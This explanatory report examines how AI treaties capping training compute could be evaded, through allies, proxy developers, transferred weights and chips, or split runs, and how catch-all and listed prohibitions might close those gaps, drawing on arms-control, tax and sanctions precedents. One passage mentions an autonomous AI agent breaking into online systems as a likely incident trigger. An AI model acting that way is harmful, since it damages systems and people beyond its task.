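# Anti-circumvention clauses for AI treaties: allies, proxy developers, transferred components and divided tasks

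## What is an anti-circumvention clause, and why would an AI treaty need one?

An anti-circumvention clause is a treaty provision in which the parties promise not to defeat the treaty's rules by indirect means. Some arms control agreements include such clauses, and export controls, sanctions law and tax treaties contain similar provisions. They are needed wherever a state or company could follow the wording of a rule and still get the result it was meant to prevent. No treaty in force limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build, but researchers have published drafts of one. The drafts mostly cap the computation used to make a system, and a developer might evade such a cap by moving computation abroad, renting it, handing it to someone else or dividing it into pieces.

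Suppose two states, A and B, agree to ban very large training runs. A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and A and B put the limit at 10^24 FLOP. Their treaty has one operative sentence, which bars each party from carrying out a training run above the limit or permitting one within its jurisdiction. State C, an ally of A, has not joined. Company D, an AI developer, has its headquarters in A. A's government still wants a model that takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit, and wants to keep claiming that it complies with the treaty.

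The simplest way is to do the work in C. C has a data centre full of AI chips, the specialised processors on which developers train nearly all large models, and it lets A use them, which is called hosting. C has not broken the treaty, because it made no promise. A may have broken its promise if its own government laboratory gave the commands, since the first half of the sentence covers what A itself does anywhere in the world. But if C's national laboratory does the run with A's money and advice and then hands over the results, it is hard to identify a treaty term that A has violated.

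Or A can leave the work to D. If D trains the model in a data centre at home, A is in breach for permitting a run within its jurisdiction, at least if it knew. So D registers a subsidiary abroad and trains the model there. Officially, this is a private firm's commercial decision, though A's government may have a contract for the finished model. A company that does restricted work for a state without formally belonging to it is a proxy developer, and to outsiders it looks much like a company with no such arrangement.

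D might also train nothing above the limit anywhere and instead export components to a laboratory in C. It could sell the laboratory chips, or send it the weights of a model that D trained at home with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the limit. Weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can continue training without repeating the computation that produced them, so C's laboratory would begin with 30 per cent of the work already done.

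Finally, D can train at home and split the run into four runs of 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP each. It saves the weights at the end of one run and loads them at the start of the next. Each run is a quarter below the limit, but together they make up the run that A and B meant to ban. A can also combine these methods, for instance by having D's subsidiary finish on C's chips what D began at home.

### What a treaty covers without such a clause

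Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main codification of the subject, a treaty creates no duties without their consent for third states, meaning states that have not joined it. B therefore has no treaty complaint against C, and can complain only to A about something A promised. A cannot promise that C will refrain from training large models, but it can promise not to use C for that purpose, not to help C do it, and perhaps to withhold chips from C if C goes ahead.

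A treaty's reach also depends on the meaning of "jurisdiction", a state's legal authority to make and enforce rules. One basis for jurisdiction is territory, which allows A to regulate whatever happens inside A, whoever does it. Another is nationality, which allows A to regulate its own citizens and companies when they act abroad, although its police cannot enforce those rules in C unless C agrees. A company usually has the nationality of the state where it is registered, so D has A's nationality, but a subsidiary registered in C has C's, even if D owns every share in it. If A's obligations cover only training runs "within its jurisdiction", it is unclear whether A must stop D's own engineers from training a model in C, since lawyers can read the phrase as covering only A's territory or as covering its nationals too.

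Without an express clause, B could still argue that A's conduct is unlawful because states must perform their treaties in good faith. That argument has some force, but the International Court of Justice held in 1988, in a case between Nicaragua and Honduras, that good faith is not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist. B would say that A's arrangement with C defeats the purpose of the treaty, A would answer that it promised nothing about C, and no sentence in the treaty would settle the matter. An express clause would give both sides specific wording to argue about.

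Drafters can write an anti-circumvention clause in three ways, and can combine them. A catch-all clause uses broad wording, such as "in any other manner", to forbid any conduct that would defeat the treaty. A list of prohibitions names each forbidden act, such as transferring chips or hosting a run. A no-conflicting-obligations clause bars parties from making international commitments that would clash with the treaty, such as a pact in which A agrees to supply C with chips for a run that A itself may not carry out.

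The limit also has gaps that don't depend on who does the work or where. Once a model is trained, people run it to answer questions or write software. Engineers call this inference, and it uses the same kinds of chips as training. A and B banned only training, so if C trains a model above the limit and offers it as an online service, everyone in A, including its army, may lawfully use it.

FLOP is also a proxy. It measures the computation used to train a model, while A and B fear what the model can do, and better methods get more capability out of the same computation each year. The cap in the example is also lower than the training computation of models that developers have already released. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1,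 a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both developers published the weights, so when a treaty with this limit came into force, anyone could already download a model above the limit and build on it.

### Two drafts of an AI treaty

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. MIRI's staff argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would probably kill everyone if developers built it with present methods. The November 2025 draft by Scher's team is the fullest text available for the kind of treaty that A and B have signed. It begins as an agreement between the United States and China, which other states would join later. MIRI's *Summary* goes through the draft's fifteen articles one by one.

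An Executive Council, at first made up of the two founding states, decides by unanimous consensus, so either state can block almost anything. The researchers accept this in order to have both states in. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body counts and inspects chips, evaluates models and keeps the technical definitions up to date. The Council appoints the body's Director-General, who can change key thresholds in an emergency for up to thirty days before the Council has to approve the change. The consensus rule would also apply when the Council decides whether a member has cheated, which matters for any anti-circumvention clause because the state under suspicion may hold a veto.

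The draft lets anyone train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer has to report the run's code, data and estimated size to the technical body, and both American and Chinese inspectors on site have to approve it. Above 10^24 FLOP, training is banned. The draft also bans post-training, the further training that developers give a model after the main run, above 10^23 FLOP. This would directly affect models like DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are already public. So that compliance can be checked, the parties would move every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip the draft uses to measure capacity, into monitored facilities.

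MIRI's proposal already deals with more of the circumvention problem than the one-sentence treaty does. D's four runs of 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP would each fall in the monitored band, so inspectors would see all four and could ask why each began where the last one stopped. They could refuse approval, although MIRI describes no rule that requires them to add the four together. Sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment need the technical body's approval, which blocks much of the export route. The ban on research into prohibited methods is broad, since no party may "conduct, assist, encourage, or share" it. The proposal therefore already has a short list of prohibitions for research, though not for training runs.

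The case of the ally is harder. The training ban covers what a party does and what it permits within its jurisdiction. Article I does not require parties to enforce the ban on states outside the agreement, only to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against them. If B pressed C to shut down its data centre, A could not lawfully shield C. It is much less clear from that phrase whether A could quietly pay for the data centre in the meantime. Article XII authorises sanctions, and in the last resort narrowly targeted cyber or military operations, if there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is attempting to develop superintelligence. A training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP in C would be smaller than the one behind DeepSeek-R1, so its size alone would hardly be such evidence. These measures would also fall on C, although A is the state that acted in bad faith towards B.

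As MIRI describes them, none of the fifteen articles is a general anti-circumvention clause. However, the *Summary* describes itself as very abbreviated, and the full draft with its commentary runs to more than fifty pages, so the full text may fill some of these gaps.

The drafters mainly deal with allies by trying to get them to join the treaty. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to extend to all countries to work. They estimate that an American pause alone would buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that the next closest actor would probably undermine a pact between the two powers within a couple of years if it were not enforced globally. They expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly every other state. If that happened, hosting by outsiders would no longer be a problem, and most exports of chips and weights would go to states under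 the same rules. An anti-circumvention clause is therefore useful mainly in the years before then, when two states have signed and their allies have not. The two-year estimate is presumably for an actor working unaided. An ally with A's chips, A's weights and some of A's engineers would need less time, and B has to decide in those early years whether the treaty is worth keeping.

MIRI calls the draft "an example of one such agreement", and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for it does not yet exist and that negotiators could choose different thresholds. This report uses it as an example because it is the only draft detailed enough to test clauses against.

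An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), sets the ban at the same 10^24 FLOP as the MIRI draft but starts regulation lower, at 10^21. It is much shorter and would be open to all states from the beginning. Parties would report their own large concentrations of hardware and promise to negotiate later about outside inspectors and an international agency, both of which the MIRI draft includes from the start. They would review the thresholds at a conference in Geneva at least once a year.

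Miotti's draft has a wider central obligation, however. Each party undertakes to prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the limit. Suppose C trains the forbidden model and A's army wants to run it. The one-sentence treaty between A and B allows this. Under Miotti's wording, A must also prohibit possession and use, so A gains far less by having an ally do the training. The wording thus blocks a form of circumvention without mentioning circumvention, which is probably the draft's neatest feature. But by the estimates MIRI cites, GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so on its face the clause would have outlawed a product that a very large number of ordinary people were already using in 2023. The MIRI draft lets existing models stay in use, which leaves a corresponding gap. Miotti's articles on general obligations, monitoring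 and disputes contain no anti-circumvention clause either, and the draft has no rule about helping a state outside the treaty to train a model that stays there.

### Where the US–China talks stand

Both drafts go far beyond anything governments are negotiating. The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). At the end of that month the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). (The Trump administration prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", which is not how MIRI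 uses the word.) Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. He added that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report such incidents.

The talks have since widened a little. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen and called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent then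 said the presidents had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement after the meeting, so for now it rests on Bessent's account. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

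The dialogue's second round was due in November, on the 27th according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. No account of its results had been found at the time of writing. On 24 November, in the Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri was still proposing that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

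None of these reports describes a limit on training or mentions an anti-circumvention clause. In MIRI's outline of the steps towards its agreement, a communication channel between officials comes in the second stage, and negotiations on verifiable limits come only after that.

Even so, the United States and China are in dispute over hosting. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, The Straits Times reported. US export rules had mainly controlled where chips went, but a customer can rent time on a chip in a third country without importing it. The United States acted alone, under its own law, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the move, Global Times reported.

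## What does a catch-all clause cover, and what does it leave uncertain?

The broadest clause that A and B could add to their treaty has a precedent in SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979. That treaty capped each side's long-range nuclear forces at a combined 2,400 missile launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles. Its catch-all is Article XII, a single sentence in which each party promises "not to circumvent the provisions of this Treaty", whether "through any other state or states, or in any other manner" (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). The sentence opens with its purpose, which is to keep the treaty viable and effective, and contains no definitions or examples.

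Suppose A and B copy the clause. The promise comes from "each Party", so it binds governments. That hardly mattered in 1979, when no private company owned intercontinental missiles, but it matters for Company D. D cannot break the clause, and A breaks it only if D's conduct counts as A's own or an arbitrator reads into the clause a duty to restrain D.

The key verb in Article XII, "circumvent", is undefined. Most readers take it to imply some intention, though nothing in the article requires one. The article prohibits circumventing "the provisions", which are narrower than the treaty's purpose. The treaty between A and B has a single provision, a cap on training. If A arranges a training run in C, A has circumvented that provision. If C trains the model on its own initiative and A's army merely subscribes to it, A has probably circumvented nothing, because the cap does not cover use.

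"Through any other state" treats C as a means for A to do something for itself. That fits a run that A commissions in C's data centre. It fits much less well when C wants the model for its own purposes and A supplies the chips out of friendship, because A has helped C get something that A may not build but has not obviously exceeded its own limit through C. "In any other manner" has to cover this case, along with subsidiaries, weights and divided runs. It is broad enough to cover them all, if the conduct counts as circumvention.

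### What it meant for NATO

The Soviet side had wanted more than it got. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions* shows each side's proposals in the negotiating text of November 1975. The Soviet version of the catch-all would have forbidden "actions which could lead to" the weakening or circumvention of the agreement. A separate Soviet article barred each side from transferring strategic arms to other states or helping to develop them, in particular by handing over components, technical descriptions or blueprints. The Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, also wanted the United States to promise to reduce the nuclear systems that could reach Soviet territory because of where they were based, chiefly American aircraft in and around Europe. In a paper attached to the draft, the United States proposed deleting both articles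 and postponing the issue.

By 1977 the argument was about cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that the United States was developing and some European governments wanted. European worries that SALT II would stop the transfer of American cruise missile technology became public at a NATO meeting that December, according to the Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II*. In April 1978 the Soviet side tentatively accepted a general clause on circumvention instead of the express ban on transfers it had demanded. The signed clause, Article XII, doesn't contain the phrase "could lead to" or mention weakening. A few weeks after signature the US government told its NATO allies that Article XII only made explicit an obligation that every party to a treaty already has. It said that existing cooperation would continue and that it would decide on future transfers case by case.

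Moscow never accepted that reading. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 464 American cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in Western Europe. A protocol to SALT II had barred the deployment of long-range cruise missiles on land, but only until the end of 1981, and the new missiles arrived from 1983. In January 1984 the Soviet government sent Washington a list of alleged violations, which included these deployments as a circumvention of the treaty. The United States answered that no provision limited the missiles any longer, so there was nothing to circumvent. The Soviet government saw a missile that could hit Soviet cities from Germany as equivalent to one launched from Montana. Both sides had held these positions since 1975, and the wording they finally agreed on did not settle the dispute. The drafting history supports the American reading, since Soviet negotiators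 had asked for a transfer ban and settled for less.

### Good faith with and without the clause

When Washington called Article XII a restatement, it took one side of an old legal argument. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires states to perform treaties in good faith. Article 31 requires good faith in interpreting them too, giving the terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. On one view, these duties already prohibit circumvention. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Convention, considered adding an express duty not to frustrate a treaty's object, but left it out in 1966 because its members thought good faith clearly implied it. Twenty years later, the International Court of Justice found, without needing an anti-circumvention clause, that the United States had acted to deprive its 1956 friendship treaty with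 Nicaragua of its object and purpose by attacking the country and imposing a trade embargo.

The other view rests on the Court's 1988 ruling that good faith creates no obligation by itself, and on the extreme facts of the 1986 case, since mining a friend's harbours ruins a friendship treaty as a whole. One run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP in C would not ruin the treaty between A and B, but it would get round its only provision. An express clause protects individual provisions, so B need not show that the whole bargain has collapsed. Lawyers also presume that negotiators intend each clause to have some effect, which makes it awkward for A to argue that this one adds nothing.

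The object and purpose of a computing cap are also hard to pin down. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and suggest a low limit for that reason. A could therefore argue that the purpose is to prevent superintelligence and that C's modest training run does not undermine it. B would reply that a precautionary limit works only if everyone keeps to it, including in cases that turn out to be harmless. B's reply is the better one, and I think most arbitrators would agree, but B would rather not depend on it.

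The US Senate never voted on SALT II, because President Carter asked for a delay after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so Article XII never came into force. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* explains that international law still bound each side to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it made clear that it would not join. When the two governments argued about circumvention, they could therefore appeal only to this implied duty and their own political pledges.

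On balance, an express clause adds least where A commissions the run in C outright, since the duty of good faith probably already prohibits that. It adds more against smaller evasions, and it gives A's own export officials text to cite when a ministry asks them to overlook one.

### Four tests, one sale

Drafters can narrow "circumvent" by stating what B has to show, and different tests lead to different outcomes in real cases. Suppose D trains a model at home with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and sells the weights to C's national laboratory at an ordinary price. D's sales staff know that the laboratory has booked enough chips for another 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, but they make the sale anyway. Months later, A's army is using the finished model under a contract that D never saw.

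Under a purpose test, a deal's legality depends on why someone acted. D wanted the money, so the sale is lawful if only D's purpose counts. A's defence ministry may have wanted the model from the start, and if its purpose counts, the arrangement is forbidden. The drafters therefore have to specify whose purpose matters. They also have to choose between a sole-purpose test, which A can always escape by adding a second purpose, and a looser one, such as "one of the main purposes". Governments rarely write their motives down, so B would have to infer them from timing, price and the lack of any other reason for the deal.

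Under an effect test, motives don't matter. D's sale would be a breach because it contributed to a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP that ended up in A's hands. But the effect would have been the same if D had published the weights openly and the laboratory had downloaded them. A pure effect test would therefore make every open release of a permitted model a possible breach.

A knowledge requirement deals with that problem fairly well. D's staff knew about the chips, so the sale is forbidden. If the laboratory had asked for the weights to run a translation service, and nothing had suggested otherwise, the same sale would be lawful. But if the treaty requires actual knowledge, D has an incentive not to question its customers, so drafters often add a duty to notice obvious warning signs.

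Materiality concerns the size of the contribution. D supplied 30 per cent of the computation, but the laboratory did 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP itself, more than twice the limit, so it could have trained a forbidden model without D. D's contribution is therefore material if the test is whether D supplied a significant share, but not if the test is whether the run depended on D's help. A numerical threshold, such as a tenth of the total computation, would settle the question, but D could then stay below it by selling weights worth 9 per cent.

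A clause could combine these tests by forbidding conduct that has the effect of exceeding the limit, where the party or company knew of that risk and made a material contribution. This would cover D's sale but, in most circumstances, not the open release. A purpose test is more useful against A's government, which is unlikely to fund a foreign data centre unintentionally.

### Two catch-alls in regular use

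Tax treaties have the most developed purpose test. States sign them to avoid taxing the same income twice, and companies route payments through whichever country has the most generous treaty. More than 100 jurisdictions have joined an OECD-led multilateral convention that amends many of these treaties at once. Under the principal purpose test in Article 7 of the convention, a tax authority refuses a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that getting the benefit was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement. The taxpayer can keep the benefit by showing that it accords with the object and purpose of the relevant treaty provisions.

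The OECD's commentary gives two examples of how the test should work. In the first, a shareholder in a country without a tax treaty assigns its right to dividends to a bank in a country with one. Without other facts, the authority should refuse the lower tax rate. In the second, a manufacturer seeking cheaper production chooses, from three similar countries, the one that has a tax treaty with its home state. It keeps the benefit because, although tax influenced its choice, it was building a real factory, and tax treaties are meant to encourage that kind of investment. Applied to D, the second example would protect a company that puts a data centre in C for cheap electricity and also likes C's looser rules, at least while it trains nothing above the limit there.

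Courts have decided few cases under the principal purpose test. In 2025 an Indian tax tribunal in Mumbai refused to apply it against an Irish company that leased aircraft to an Indian airline, accepting that the company had commercial reasons to be in Ireland, a centre of aircraft leasing. A Canadian case on an older, domestic rule against abusive tax avoidance is more worrying for anyone drafting a catch-all. Alta Energy had moved its shares to a Luxembourg company so that a gain of more than 380 million Canadian dollars would escape Canadian tax, and it conceded that it did so to avoid tax. In 2021 a majority of Canada's Supreme Court still let it keep the treaty exemption, because Canada had knowingly agreed to an exemption that broad. If A and B knew when they signed that allies had data centres and did not address this in the treaty, A could likewise argue that B had knowingly accepted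 the gap.

Under the tax test, an authority that suspects abuse can refuse the lower rate, and the taxpayer must then challenge the refusal in court. B can do something similar only if the treaty gives A a benefit that B or a treaty body can withhold. Chip sales might be such a benefit under the MIRI draft, because the technical body approves them and could refuse a suspicious buyer.

Sanctions law emphasizes effect and knowledge. Article 12 of Regulation 833/2014, the European Union's main set of trade restrictions on Russia, forbids people to participate "knowingly and intentionally" in activities whose "object or effect" is to circumvent its prohibitions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the same wording in a regulation on Iran in the 2011 Afrasiabi case. German prosecutors had charged three men over a furnace that went to an Iranian company, allegedly on behalf of a sanctioned firm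 that made missiles. The Court required both knowledge and intent, but held that a person has them if he is aware that his participation may have the effect of circumvention and accepts that possibility, even if he does not actively want to defeat the sanctions. The EU wrote this test into Article 12 in 2024.

By that standard, D's sales staff are probably liable, since they knew about the chips and taking the money looks much like accepting the possibility. Article 10 would protect an employee who neither knew nor had reasonable cause to suspect that they were infringing the rules.

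The catch-all in Article 12 had been in force since 2014, but it did not stop trade from being rerouted. After 2022, European exports of restricted kinds of goods to several of Russia's neighbours rose steeply, and much of the increase evidently went on to Russia. In 2023 the EU added more specific tools, including a power to halt exports of named goods to named countries and a duty on exporters of certain goods to forbid re-export to Russia in their contracts. Prosecutors can use the catch-all against a broker whose messages they have seized, but it is far less useful against thousands of shipments, each with a plausible buyer in Kyrgyzstan. AI chips move through third countries in much the same way.

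### "By any means"

In Article I of the MIRI draft, each party undertakes not to develop superintelligence "by any means", which sounds like Article XII's "in any other manner". The phrase broadens the ways a party could break that promise, but the promise covers only superintelligence, which nobody has built, and the computing caps are in a later article. If A trains a model of 3 × 10^24 FLOP in C, B would have to show under Article I that A was trying to develop superintelligence, and the size of the run would hardly prove it. The words would matter if A pursued superintelligence through a technique that needs little computation, or through a secret joint project with C. To cover the caps, a drafter would need to add similar words to the training article, for instance by forbidding a party to exceed the limit by any means, "directly or through others".

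### When open wording deters

Lawyers call a provision such as 10^24 FLOP a rule and one such as "shall not circumvent" a standard. In 1992 the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the two in economic terms. A rule takes more work to write, because the drafters must decide its content in advance, while a standard takes more work to apply, because someone must decide what it means after the act. Rules are therefore better when the same conduct happens often, and standards are better when cases are rare and differ from one another. On that reasoning, D's everyday sales need rules, and a secret bargain between A and C is better left to a standard.

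Another argument for standards is that they make evasion harder to plan. D can plan its runs to stay under a numerical limit, as it does with four runs of 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, but it can't do that if it doesn't know where the limit is. The same uncertainty affects honest companies, which may give up useful trade to be safe. It also helps whichever government is more willing to make accusations. B could call any awkward contract between D and C a circumvention, and A could dismiss every complaint as bad faith.

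The SALT negotiators tried both general and specific wording to limit the growth of missile silos. The first agreement, in 1972, said that neither side would significantly increase the dimensions of its silos. Both governments understood this to mean no more than 10 to 15 per cent, but they did not specify whether the limit applied to depth, diameter or volume. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, a missile with about 45 per cent more volume than the one it replaced. Washington had announced its own, stricter reading beforehand, but in the end it did not treat the missile as a breach. SALT II set a specific limit of 32 per cent on the increase in a silo's volume. The Vladivostok accord of 1974 was also ambiguous. It covered missiles carried by bombers, which Moscow insisted included cruise missiles and Washington insisted meant only ballistic ones. The dispute helped to delay SALT II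 for more than four years.

Numerical limits did not end all disputes. The 1972 agreement banned new launchers for intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union soon began building silos that looked like them. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists the silos among the alleged infractions. Moscow said they were launch control centres. Inspection or satellite photographs could help to settle that dispute because it was about a fact, but they could not settle a dispute about what "circumvent" means.

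Negotiators can also keep an open-ended word and agree privately on what it covers. The 1975 draft allowed "no significant increase" in the number of test launchers, and an accompanying agreed statement defined "significant" as 15 per cent or more. Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a set of such statements with SALT II, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but attached none to Article XII.

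A catch-all clause probably deters circumvention when someone other than the accused decides what it means and can impose a penalty short of ending the treaty. Tax authorities and criminal courts can do both. SALT II provided a standing commission to discuss ambiguous situations and a right to withdraw on six months' notice, but few options between the two. Even without a judge, a catch-all clause has some deterrent effect in blatant cases, since A would struggle to explain why its army had paid for the whole training run in C.

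Catch-all clauses fail when negotiators use them instead of resolving an existing disagreement, as the American and Soviet governments did over cruise missiles. If B asks during the talks whether A's laboratories may rent C's chips, and A will not answer, a ban on circumvention "in any other manner" will not settle the question later. B would do better to get an answer before it signs, or to assume that A intends to allow the rentals.

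## What does a list of specific prohibitions do better, and how does it go out of date?

If A does answer by promising that its laboratories will not rent C's chips, B will want the treaty to include that promise word for word. A clause made up of such promises is a list of prohibitions. A and B might agree that no agency or company of either state may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP in a state outside the treaty, sell AI chips to such a state, or send it the weights of a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP.

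Company D can know from the list what it is forbidden to do. D's lawyers can turn the list into instructions for the sales staff, which is hard to do with a ban on circumvention "in any other manner". D's sale of weights to C's national laboratory might or might not be lawful under a catch-all, but it breaches the list because D trained the model with more than 10^23 FLOP and the laboratory is in C.

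B also has less to prove, because A's intent doesn't matter. B needs to show only how much computation the model took and who received the file, and A cannot admit both facts and still deny the breach. B may struggle to establish them, since a copied file leaves little trace, but inspectors can at least look for evidence. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs, and British engineers who saw her in dry dock could tell that she was well over the 10,000-ton limit Italy had agreed to.

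### Warships for other navies

The 10,000-ton limit came from the Washington Naval Treaty, which the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan signed in February 1922. The treaty limited battleships and battlecruisers, which it calls capital ships, to a displacement of 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. It limited aircraft carriers to 27,000 tons, with a few exceptions.

The five powers' shipyards also built for foreign navies, and a government could quickly take over a ship built for another state. In August 1914 Britain seized two battleships that its yards had built for the Ottoman Empire. If the treaty had counted only the parties' own fleets, each party could have kept oversized ships in its yards under another state's name.

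The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty's size limits apply to ships "acquired by, or constructed by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" the parties. Under Article XV, any warship that a party's yard builds for a state outside the treaty must keep to the limits on displacement and armament for its type. Without this article, a British yard could have put 18-inch guns on a 35,000-ton battleship for Brazil, because the articles on calibre cover only ships "of" the parties. Article XVI requires the builder's government to tell the other parties when the contract was signed and the keel laid, and to give them the ship's dimensions. Under Article XVII, a party at war may not use a warship that its yards are building for another state. The full text is in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

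Article XVIII covers existing ships. Each party promises not to dispose of a warship "by gift, sale or any mode of transfer" in such a way that it may become a warship in a foreign navy. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924) has the same wording. The phrase "may become" makes the seller's purpose irrelevant, and the Soviet Union later wanted "could lead to" to do the same in SALT II. "Any mode of transfer" is a catch-all, but the ban covers only warships that could end up in foreign navies, so a party could still sell an old cruiser for scrap. A 1936 naval treaty repeated the ban and mentioned submarines by name, according to a copy at the National Library of New Zealand.

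Brazil had not signed the treaty and could build whatever it liked at home, but the treaty still affected it because it depended on foreign yards, most of which were in the five signatory states. Germany, the other large exporter before the war, was under the stricter limits of the Treaty of Versailles. A and B would have similar influence over C as long as C cannot get advanced chips elsewhere.

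If A and B adapted the 1922 wording, it would say that no model above the limit may be "acquired by, or trained by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" either party. If C trains the model and A's army takes a copy, A has acquired it. If A pays C to train the model, C has trained it for A. But if D's subsidiary trains a model in C and sells it to a bank there, the wording probably doesn't cover the model. It is also unclear whether A's army "acquires" a model by subscribing to it online, a question that never arose with battleships.

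Article XV also had gaps. It limited the size of each ship but not the number, so the parties' yards could build any number of 35,000-ton capital ships for other countries, even though the parties had agreed to lay down almost none of their own for ten years. It covered only ships built within a party's jurisdiction, so a British firm could help a foreign yard to build a larger ship. Neither Article XV nor Article XVIII mentions guns, engines or plans sold separately.

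### Acts the list does not name

When a treaty forbids some acts by name, a lawyer can argue that it permits the rest. Suppose the list bans selling chips to C, and A lends them instead. A will say that the negotiators thought about chips and decided to ban only sales. A has some support from the 1927 *Lotus* case, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on a state's freedom cannot be presumed. B can cite a 2016 judgment in a case between Nicaragua and Colombia, in which the International Court of Justice said that an inference like A's is warranted only if it fits the rest of the text, its context and the treaty's object and purpose. With a list this short, B's reply is reasonable, but the two governments are then arguing about the treaty's purpose, which the list was meant to avoid.

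A list of specific prohibitions also shows people who want to evade it what they can still do. The 1922 Washington treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count towards each navy's total. In 1929 Japan laid down the *Ryujo*, planned at about 8,000 tons, without breaking the treaty. The 1930 London treaty redefined a carrier as any ship built exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement" (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). The Washington treaty also capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons but did not limit their number, so navies competed in building cruisers of exactly that size.

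### Nvidia's A800 and H800

American controls on AI chips went through the same cycle much faster. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence, which it would normally refuse, for selling China any chip that met two conditions. The chip had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power now called total processing performance (TPP) and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Both properties matter for large training runs, in which thousands of chips work on one model and constantly pass results to each other. Nvidia's A100 only just met the conditions, and its newer H100 met them easily.

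A month later Nvidia announced it was selling Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. By March 2023 it had also made a slowed version of the H100, called the H800. The company said, correctly, that the A800 met the government's clear test for reduced export control.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence needed under October 2022 rule | Licence needed under October 2023 rule |
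|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No |

The Commerce Department concluded that the slower chips gave China "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a report by the American think tank CSIS. On 17 October 2023 the department dropped the condition on link speed. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, as did some less powerful chips with high processing power for their size. The new rule covered the A800 and H800, but China's developers had already had a year to buy them, and CSIS reports that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s.

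Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 fell just under a new band of controls that started at 2,400. Since the rule no longer measured link speed, the H20 had the H100's fast links again. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too, and the government has since changed its policy more than once on which sales to license.

It is hard to say whether Nvidia's A800 chip was a circumvention. Nvidia designed it to fall below a limit, so it would fail a test based on purpose. But a government that publishes a precise limit so that companies can plan around it has little reason to complain when they do. If A's chip designers did the same under a treaty, B would be in a worse position than the Commerce Department was, because B couldn't rewrite the rule alone.

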